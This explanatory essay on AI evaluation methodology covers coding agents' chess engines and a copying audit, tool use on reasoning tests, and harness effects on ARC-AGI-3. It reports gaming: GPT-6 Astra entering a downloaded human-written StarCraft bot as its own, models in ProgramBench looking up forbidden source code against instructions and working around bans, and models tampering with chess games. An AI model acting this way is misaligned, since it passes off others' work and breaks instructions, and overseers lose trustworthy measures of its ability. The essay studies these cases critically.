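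The result also depends on how strong the existing programs are. In Connect Four, no program can do better than perfect play, and a small network with some search can get close to it. In StarCraft, the standard is set by the best human programmers, who had far more than an hour to work. If the StarCraft models had faced only the demonstration bots, the test might have looked like a success. The Connect Four programs could not have won a single game if they had always moved second.

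Chess has exact rules, a well-known algorithm and practice games that take little compute. A current model with an hour or two could probably write a working engine that beats many models playing unaided, since Acher and Jézéquel's typical session took little longer than that. Its engine would have almost no chance against the existing engine Stockfish at full strength. With so little time, alpha-beta search would be a safer choice than AlphaZero's method. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's training games, whereas an alpha-beta engine with a simple evaluation function can play as soon as its code is correct.

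## Solvers that are recalled or copied

Instead of designing a chess engine, a model can write out one it remembers from training, build on an existing library, or download Stockfish and play its moves. Any of these could win games, but they take very different amounts of programming. A tester has to know whose work a strong engine is before treating it as evidence of the model's ability.

### From derived to downloaded

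| Origin of the solver | Chess example | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the rules | A model that knows only the rules of chess works out that it can search ahead, and how | The method and the code |
| Rebuilt from known techniques | A model writes its own alpha-beta search, having learned the method in training | The code and the choice of techniques |
| Reproduced from memory | A model writes out Sunfish, a small open-source engine, down to its values for the pieces | Recall of somebody else's code |
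| Assembled from a library | A model takes its legal moves from an existing package and writes the rest | Part of the code |
| Downloaded whole | A model fetches Stockfish and plays the moves it returns | A few commands |

One engine can mix these, for example by combining a library's move generation with a search the model wrote. A test on ordinary chess is unlikely to show a model deriving search from the rules, because models learn about alpha-beta search in training. The rules of generalised chess were new to Gemini, but the researchers supplied the search. A model that had to write its own would probably have used a method it already knew.

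It can also be hard to tell whether a model has rebuilt code or reproduced it. Human programmers who learned alpha-beta search from a textbook write it from memory too, and that isn't usually considered copying. It is more useful to ask whether the model has reproduced a general method or the specific text and numbers of one program.

### An audit of 29 engines

Acher and Jézéquel looked for four kinds of evidence of copying in the 29 engines that their coding agents were supposed to write from scratch:

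- packages that the project lists as requirements
- chess libraries that the engine's core files import
- "fingerprints" of well-known chess programs, such as distinctive constants and function names from Stockfish or Sunfish
- statements in the session transcripts that the agent had ported or adapted existing code

The core files were checked separately from tools such as test scripts, which can use a chess library even when the engine does not. Of the 29 engines, 27 were classed as written from scratch, one relied on a library for its moves, and one matched a fingerprint. No agent stated that it had ported or adapted a known engine, although some mentioned Sunfish as a model for the design.

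Each check can miss copying. The fingerprints cover only programs in the researchers' catalogue, and an agent could avoid leaving any by renaming the functions and changing the constants. The transcripts help only if the agent wrote down what it was doing, and the main transcripts for six of the 29 engines had not survived. The agents also had internet access throughout. Acher and Jézéquel therefore say that the audit supports but does not prove the view that the engines are not copies.

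They consider the question trivial for languages such as APL and Lean, in which they found no earlier engine of similar scope to copy. But an agent can still translate an engine from another language, as Codex did when Acher asked it to port the Java engine to Rust.

### Similar methods, different code

To look more closely, Acher and Jézéquel compared how 26 engines carry out quiescence search, which follows captures until a position is calm. They used two measures of similarity. Both divide what two pieces of code have in common by everything found in either of them:

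similarity = items in both / items in at least one

Textual similarity is based on the words and symbols in the code, excluding the language's own keywords. Similarity of method is based on a checklist of 13 techniques. The COBOL and Rocq engines each use four of these techniques and have three in common. Together they use five different techniques, so their similarity of method is 3/5, or 60%. Their textual similarity is only 8%.

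The engines often share a design without sharing much text. One pair, in Java and C, has a method similarity of 88%, while textual similarity between engines in different languages is typically 15% to 30%. The highest textual similarity of any pair is 47%, between a Java engine and its direct translation into Rust.

Low textual similarity is weaker evidence against translation than it looks. If a known translation between two fairly similar languages scores only 47%, a translation from Java into Rocq might score far lower. The measures also compare the agents' engines with one another rather than with Stockfish or Sunfish, so two engines copied from different sources could look unrelated. Without a similarity score for engines that people wrote independently, it is hard to say whether 15% to 30% is high or low.

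The checklist has errors, which tend to hide similarities. It gives the Java and Rocq engines a similarity of 38%, partly because the software missed three basic techniques in the Rocq code. Counting them raises the figure to six techniques out of eight, or 75%.

The shared design follows the public literature on chess programming, especially the Chess Programming Wiki. All 26 engines go through the same basic steps, and 19 of them, written in 11 languages, use the wiki's term "stand pat" for the score a player would have after making no further captures.

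Eleven engines also use delta pruning, which skips captures that can't gain enough to matter. Suppose an engine that measures scores in hundredths of a pawn has found a line worth 300 and now reaches a position worth −700. If it assumes one capture can gain at most 950, the score could rise only to 250, so the engine stops looking at captures there. In all 11 engines, this maximum is between 900 and 950, the value in the wiki's article.

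Acher and Jézéquel regard the number as the clearest sign of a common source and think independent work would not have reproduced it so precisely. This argument is less convincing for 900 than for 950. A queen is conventionally worth nine pawns, so a programmer estimating the most a single capture could win would naturally arrive at 900.

Other numbers do not match known sources. Acher and Jézéquel extracted the evaluation code of ten engines and found neither Sunfish's piece values (280 for a knight, 479 for a rook and 929 for a queen) nor the wiki's simplified set in any of them. The Lean engine scores a piece's position with geometric formulas, where most engines use a table, and the SQL engine evaluates positions with a database query.

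The engines also tend to lack the same refinements, such as searching for ways out of check during quiescence search. An agent that had reproduced a mature engine would probably have included them. These omissions and the unfamiliar piece values make it most likely that the agents rebuilt their engines from techniques learned in training.

### Two borrowed engines and a constraint that held

The fingerprint match came from an engine that was supposed to be written in CSS. Codex's early drafts used CSS only to draw the board. They generated the moves with python-chess, a Python library that implements the rules of chess, and Codex did not draw attention to the import.

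Claude Code used CSS more extensively in a separate project called ChessCSS. It moved the rules of chess and move generation into about 55,000 CSS rules, leaving a small amount of JavaScript to handle input and output and run the game. This took 31 rounds of changes, with an expert repeatedly directing the agent back to the constraint. Codex had no such direction at first, and using a library was a much easier way to get a working program.

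The Rust case is less clear-cut. Codex wrote the search and the evaluation function but took the board representation, move generation and legality checks from a published Rust package called chess. The engine was still in Rust, and Rust programmers routinely use packages this way. Acher's standard request asked for a chess engine in a given language and did not mention libraries, so Codex had arguably followed it. But Acher and Jézéquel wanted to know whether an agent could build the whole engine, and half of this one was someone else's work. They had Claude Code start again without the package, and the new engine was stronger.

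A perft test would not have exposed the borrowing. A correct count from the first Rust engine is evidence that the package works, not that Codex can write a move generator. For the same reason, Acher and Jézéquel kept each engine's tests independent of the engine. If an engine and its test both get their moves from python-chess, they will agree even where the library is wrong. The researchers also read the changes to each engine's core files, searched them for chess libraries, and redirected the agent if they found one.

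In another session, Claude Code was using a Python program to generate its Brainfuck chess engine. Acher asked whether the chess logic should be written in Python instead, with Brainfuck handling input and output. Claude Code argued for keeping every chess decision in Brainfuck, even though this meant extra work.

Acher and Jézéquel conclude that an agent can keep to a constraint when someone names it. Their evidence is only one session, though, and the question itself drew attention to the constraint. Codex's Brainfuck engine kept part of its logic in Python, according to its documentation. It still counts among the 27 engines written from scratch because the audit checked for borrowed chess code, not for code in the wrong language.

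### GPT-6 Astra and Stardust

In October 2026, a model went further and used somebody else's finished program. StarSkirmish, the contest in which models write StarCraft bots, held a live event where bots by Claude and GPT-6 Astra played each other and a human-written bot called Pluto. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), when Astra's bot was struggling, Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-written bots, which Bruce Nielsen created in 2020, and entered it in the contest.

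The organiser, Kai McPheeters, let the model continue rather than disqualify it, writing that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated". Two days later he asked in a post whether Astra could avoid a record of 0–1000, and then answered that it could not. Astra's results with Stardust would therefore have been a very poor guide to the strength of its own bot.

Most of the press called this cheating. Kotzer (2026) wrote of lying and stealing in a Kotaku article with the same headline as Slashdot's post, and Lane also called the download theft. The contest gave each model an hour to develop a bot, and a model that enters Stardust has not developed one. The headline's claim that Astra was frustrated is harder to support, since downloading a bot is not evidence of feelings.

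IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that others saw the episode as a sign of resourcefulness. If the goal is to win and the internet is available, using the best existing program is sensible. A person who asked for a strong chess move would rather have Stockfish's answer than one from an engine the model had just written. The rules, as Slashdot quotes them, also don't explicitly ban downloads.

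StarCraft programmers also share code freely, but they distinguish between building on a bot and entering a copy of it. *Steamhammer*, the home page of a bot of that name, says the bot descends from Dave Churchill's open-source UAlbertaBot and recommends it as a starting point for new bots. Steamhammer's author names the source and has added a great deal to it. Churchill organises an annual StarCraft competition at Memorial University of Newfoundland, and the competition's website says it does not want "multiple copies of the same bot competing".

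The two readings differ on how to judge Astra's conduct, but under both, the games played by Stardust measure Nielsen's programming. McPheeters therefore had good reason to remove the code, whether or not Astra had broken a rule.

### How often models look for source code

A single incident can't show how common this behaviour is. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar by giving models a working program and its documentation and asking them to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. In the main experiment, nine models worked without internet access, and none completely reproduced any program.

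In a further experiment, the researchers gave four of the models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine judges, three copies each of three language models, read the record of each attempt and voted on whether the model had looked up the original source code or submitted the original program in disguise. A majority found a violation in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini.

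For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations, or between 16% and 34% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues measured the overall range of 1% to 36% with internet access, but Acher and Jézéquel cite it as if it came from a sandbox without access.

GPT-5 mini's rate may be low because it makes too few requests to come across the source code, rather than because it follows rules more closely. In the main experiment it averaged 15 requests per task, compared with 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

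The rates are also uncertain because the judges often disagreed, on as many as 57% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of packages that the original program used, but not the program's own source code, and five of the nine judges called this a violation. In another, it read a package's public documentation online, and four of the nine called this a violation. A chess test would raise the same questions, since an agent might read the Chess Programming Wiki's article on delta pruning, or look at how python-chess handles en passant before writing its own version.

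Yang and colleagues first tried to list everything that was forbidden, but the more capable models found ways around the list. For instance, a model that could not clone the original project might install it as a package and read the source code. The researchers eventually gave up on detection and blocked internet access altogether.

Blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from recalling source code. To test for this, Yang and colleagues repeated the main experiment but required each model to use a different programming language from the original. If the models had mostly been reproducing the original code from memory, all of them should have done worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, but the three GPT models improved and the rest barely changed. The two Claude models may have done worse because they could rely less on recall or because the new language was less suitable.

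The finished programs also differed greatly from the originals. Those that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the programs they imitated. Direct recall therefore seems to have played a limited part, as it did with the chess engines.

Some models set to beat a strong chess engine have interfered with the game instead of playing it.

### What a test has to specify

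A tester should decide in advance which libraries the model may use. The instruction "Write a chess engine in Python" could allow python-chess or rule it out, and the two versions test different skills. A forbidden library should also be absent from the computer. This is easy to overlook when the match software uses python-chess to check moves, since an agent on the same machine can import it without internet access.

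Testers need to limit network access by technical means as well as by instruction, because many models in ProgramBench looked up source code after being told not to. With a closed network, however, the tester must install every compiler and manual the model will need, and the results are less representative of ordinary use, where agents can go online. Acher and Jézéquel left the internet open to observe agents in realistic conditions, so they needed an audit afterwards.

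Installed programs are a particular problem in chess because an agent needs strong opponents to practise against. If the tester provides Stockfish for this purpose, the agent could submit it in place of its own engine. ProgramBench had a similar problem because each model had to be able to run the program it was imitating. Before scoring, Yang and colleagues deleted every file identical to the original program, so a submission that only called it would fail. A chess tester can do the same by moving the agent's engine to a clean computer without Stockfish and running the match from a separate machine. Someone would still have to read the code to check that the submission does not contain a modified copy of Stockfish.

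The tester also has to say what counts as the model's own work. Forbidding known techniques makes little sense, since human programmers use them too. A reasonable rule for chess would let the model use any method it remembers but require it to write the move generation, search and evaluation itself, without reproducing a particular engine's code. A tester can further reduce the role of memory by changing the rules of the game or requiring an unusual programming language, though both also change how hard the task is.

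Finally, the tester should state what happens after a violation. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code, Acher repeated the Rust experiment, and Yang and colleagues counted a flagged attempt as a failure. The same behaviour can get different scores under these policies. If a model borrows code in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in half of the others, it scores 40% when borrowing counts as failure and 50% when the tester reruns those attempts until the model does its own work.

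## Reasoning tests taken with and without code

Outside games, the same model can take the same test twice, once with the ability to run code and once without. The effect of code varies by test. Access to a Python interpreter raised some models' scores from 0% to 100% on large versions of one puzzle, added five points in a mathematics contest, and made no difference on another puzzle. One of the largest gaps between two published scores for the same model was on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and it did not involve code.

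### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

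M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, and so M(n) = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 32,767 with fifteen. A program of a few lines can print the solution for any number of discs, but a model that writes out the moves itself has to get every one right.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, but could not run code. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

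Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the test. One objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had scored models as failing these versions.

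Lawsen also argued that the output limit distorted the Tower of Hanoi results. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Lawsen therefore asked four models for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 discs. Writing out the moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens, but the models wrote the function in under 5,000, with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

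Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about River Crossing and dropped the versions with six or more pairs. They noted that models mostly failed even the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves to solve. They also removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

The output limit does not explain the collapse at seven or eight discs, because the eight-disc move list takes only about 2,550 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar test with up to eight discs in which no answer was cut off. In a revised comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and with eight discs the models typically made their first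 wrong move at around move 40 of 255.

Another explanation is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 discs only 44% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but a constant error rate does not fit the results on shorter puzzles. At one error in 40 moves, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Errors evidently became more frequent as the number of discs grew, which supports Shojaee and colleagues.

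The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. The models knew the method well enough to write it as a program, but they could not carry it out reliably in text. Lawsen takes the program as evidence of intact reasoning, but this evidence is weak because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can recall the solution.

That is one of Apple's reasons for withholding code. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model can understand a problem and follow a long series of steps, and they thought a well-known program would reveal nothing about either. They compare the model to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They add that code is worth allowing when the program is not already known and the model has to work it out.

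They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow steps on its own could write complex code. This argument is weaker, because models wrote a correct program for a puzzle they could not solve move by move, and coding agents have since built whole chess engines.

### The same puzzles with a Python interpreter

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) repeated Apple's four puzzles with and without Python, using two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and a reasoning version of each. Each model made five attempts at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13. The table gives the number of successes out of 30, first without Python and then with it.

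| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 12 → 30 | 15 → 30 | 6 → 30 | 6 → 30 |
| Blocks World | 7 → 6 | 9 → 30 | 5 → 12 | 10 → 30 |
| River Crossing | 0 → 0 | 1 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With nine or more discs, every model failed every attempt at the Tower of Hanoi without Python and succeeded every time with it. When the models wrote code and worked out its output themselves, they again failed every attempt at those sizes. The benefit came from running the code, as in Tong and colleagues' larger experiment on algorithmic tasks.

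With Python, each model's score on a puzzle is the same at all six sizes. Each attempt probably produced one program that handled every size, so the 30 successes are closer to five independent results.

In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Python made the two ordinary models worse at the smallest version, which has three blocks: DeepSeek-V3 fell from four successes out of five to one, and Qwen 3 from five to two. A person or a model can solve three blocks without a program, but a general program that gets any rule wrong fails at every size. The reasoning models wrote correct programs every time, so code helped them.

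The River Crossing results are doubtful. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in four of five attempts even with seven to 13 pairs, but they also report using Apple's boat sizes, which make those versions impossible to solve. Either the boat was larger than reported or the scoring accepted illegal crossings.

The results for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides, are also odd. With three checkers of each colour, there are only 140 possible arrangements, and the solution takes 15 moves. A simple search program would find it at once, but every model failed every attempt. Song and colleagues conclude that models still cannot solve some hard problems even with tools. For a puzzle this small, a misleading prompt or a scoring fault seems at least as likely an explanation.

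Khan and colleagues describe how code can also help a model check its plan. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and sometimes called solvable versions "logically impossible". With Python, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved versions with up to five pairs by trying every possible series of crossings, shortest first.

That search becomes too large with 20 pairs and a boat for four, so each model had to find a shortcut. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and gave the result as its answer. The first plan o4-mini tried was also faulty, but the model simulated the crossings, found the error, and switched to a plan that worked. These single examples cannot rank the two models, but they show why one model can benefit much more than another from the same interpreter.

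### Paired scores from developers

Companies that release models sometimes publish scores for the same test with and without tools. They do this most often for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test on many models, says the questions have clear answers that a quick internet search cannot find.

The table's Humanity's Last Exam scores come from developers' figures collected and published by R&D World (2026) in June and by Vellum after the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The last row covers the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, and its figures come from The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*.

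| Test | Model | Date | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | Listed only as "tools" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | Listed only as "tools" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | By June 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Web search, fetching pages, code execution |
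| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | Listed only as "tools" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Listed only as "tools" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Listed only as "tools" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Listed only as "tools" |
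| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5.0 | Code execution |

The AIME row isolates the effect of computing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can often count the cases directly or check the arithmetic. The 2025 contest had 30 problems, so the five-point gain is one and a half problems on average. Code could not have added more, because the model was already close to full marks without it. GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools soon afterwards, so code cannot raise its score on this contest.

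The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret, because the version with tools usually changes several things at once. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, lists web search, fetching web pages, code execution and calling tools from within a program. The software also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens, which let the model continue for up to three million tokens. Any of these changes could have produced the 7.9-point gain, which corresponds to about 200 questions.

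To separate the effect of code from that of search, a developer would have to run the test four times: with neither, with code only, with search only, and with both. None of the Humanity's Last Exam pairs in the table separates the two effects, so they are poor evidence of how much a model gains from writing programs. Tests that offer code alone, such as AIME, are better evidence.

Unlike code, search might also let a model raise its score by finding answers online instead of working them out, since the questions have been discussed there. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the test. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript for signs that the tested model had retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong.

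Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, excludes results obtained with tools from its official leaderboard. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects those results separately. Zoom also complains that published rankings mix scores on all the questions with scores on the text-only ones, so two scores can differ even when the model and tools are the same.

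Tools reduced the differences between models. The scores of the three models in Vellum's collection span 4.3 points without tools and 1.4 points with them. Claude Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but scored 0.2 points lower with them. That 0.2-point difference is five questions and could easily be chance. The range may have narrowed because search supplies facts the weaker models had not learned, while all of the models fail the hardest questions with or without tools.

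A model using tools can score lower than another model without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57.2% for that model on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, below Claude Fable 5.1's 60.9% without them.

### FrontierMath and its built-in Python

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the research group behind the chess puzzle test described earlier. Models can write and run Python in the standard test. This suits the problems, whose answers are exact values that software can check. A mathematician working on them would also use a computer to test small cases or calculate the final value. Without code, a model could find the right argument and still fail because of a long calculation.

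Because of this choice, the usual score doesn't show how much a model depends on Python. A model could use Python for every problem or hardly at all and get the same score. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores on Tier 4, the hardest set, of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not publish scores for the same models without code alongside them.

The reliability of these figures also depends on careful reporting. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the figure for Claude Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78%. That change is larger than all but one of the gains from tools in the table above.

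### ARC-AGI-3 and purpose-built harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, turns off code execution by default and promises to disclose any exception. It also turns off web search, because a search could leak the unpublished games.

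The foundation tries to give people and models the same conditions, and the people it tested had no code interpreter. It also excludes harnesses built for the test from its official ranking, because their designers can build their own knowledge of the games into them. One such harness, which came second in a 2026 contest run by ARC Prize, has hand-written rules that favour clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours, so its author deserves part of the credit for any game it wins that way.

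Knowledge of one game may not transfer to others. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Purpose-built harnesses can enter a separate community ranking, which the foundation does not normally verify. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, calls work on harnesses economically valuable but warns against treating harness scores as progress towards general intelligence. It also predicts that the most general ideas will end up inside the models' own services. Outside researchers first applied step-by-step reasoning to models as a technique, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

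At first, being able to run code was not enough for a high score. In May 2026, the foundation adapted a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw to play the games with memory and code execution. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that it scored 5.2%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, without such tools, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Those two models played a different set of games, so the comparison is loose, but 5.2% is still a low score.

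Memory mattered much more. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. When the conversation became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

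OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the private reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model could not run code in either version.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features the model's developer built for managing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on non-public games.

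| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

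With the Standard harness, the model did better with reasoning turned off than at low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference.

The Next Web's headline is only partly fair in crediting the 99.9% to the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games, so the foundation's objection to purpose-built harnesses does not apply to it. A human player also remembers what they were planning a moment ago, which a model cannot do if the harness deletes its reasoning. OpenAI adds that its models learn to work with their past reasoning available and run that way in its products.

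The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and explains in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. The foundation treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and labels each result by harness.

Other researchers have given models code for these games. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps a log of everything it has seen and searches it with programs. On the public games, the agent scored within two to four points of the strongest earlier harnesses while using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens.

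ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it wrote its own solvers. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. Astra had already scored 99.9% without code, so code could barely raise its score on this test.

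### Better answers with weaker reasoning

Code can improve a model's answers while making its explanations worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested this on 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not enough. For example, code can find a pattern in the first thousand cases, but a solution still needs an argument that the pattern continues.

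Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that models with a code interpreter used it correctly and gained up to 19.3 percentage points on final answers. But the models often treated the program's output as a substitute for an argument. Their written reasoning was shallower than when they worked without code, and it became less coherent as they made more calls to the interpreter. The researchers call this "Tool-Induced Myopia".

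Whether this counts as harm depends on what the test is for. Someone who only needs the number is better off with the interpreter. A teacher marking proofs, or a mathematician who wants to know why a result holds, would find the solutions less useful even though more of the answers were right. The change would count as an improvement on a test scored only by final answers.

A model may also call a tool and ignore its output. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) covers tools for working with images, not code, but its method would also suit code. The researchers intervened in the runs of six models on five benchmarks to separate the effect of a tool's output from the effect of calling the tool. Some models requested an image and then answered without using it. Others used the image but planned their requests badly. Most of the overall gain came from the minority of cases in which the model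 needed the tool and used its result.

Researchers could run the same check on a mathematics test by replacing the interpreter's output with a wrong value. If the model still gave the right answer, either it did not need the program for that problem or it noticed that the value could not be right.

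## What a score for unaided reasoning means

Whether a model should have a Python interpreter during a test depends on what the test is for. An unaided chess rating measures how well a model picks moves without running code. People often use the rating to judge how well the model reasons in general or what it could do at work, but even an accurate measure of chess play can be poor evidence for either.

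### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to tests of language models and describe several kinds of evidence for it. A test should cover all the important parts of the ability, and its scores should predict performance in real settings. Scores should also agree more closely with other tests of the same ability than with tests of unrelated abilities. If a chess rating measures planning, models with high ratings should do well on other planning tests, and the ratings should predict those results better than results on trivia tests.

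Many tests don't come with evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of this, called construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review recommends measuring only the intended ability. A model that forfeits a chess game over a badly formatted reply loses points for its formatting, so a tester should allow another try or test formatting separately. Whether to allow code depends on what the intended ability is. Writing software is unrelated to choosing moves, so it could distort a score meant to measure that skill. But if the test is meant to measure solving a problem by any available means, banning code makes the score depend on accurate calculation in text.

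The choice of questions raises a similar problem. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME mathematics contest forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's unaided score on those questions would not predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. They knew that unsupported objects fall, even though the way they handled toys had suggested otherwise.

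Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in language ability.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests language models on six video games, with or without software that describes the screen in text and keeps a record of past moves. Without the software, 40% of runs failed to beat random play, compared with 13.3% with it. The model chose every move either way, so the low scores without the software partly reflected trouble reading the screen.

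When a model writes a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the computer carries out a method the model already knows, without mistakes. A chess engine instead examines millions of positions that the model never considered, and can find a move that the model could not have chosen or explained. A strong move from an engine the model wrote is therefore evidence that the model knows how to program chess, but not that it understands the position.

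Equal conditions are not always fair. Firestone argues that different minds sometimes need different versions of a task. A person sees a chessboard at a glance, while a model may have to reconstruct it from a line of FEN notation, so they face different tasks even when neither can use a computer.

### Ability with a computer at hand

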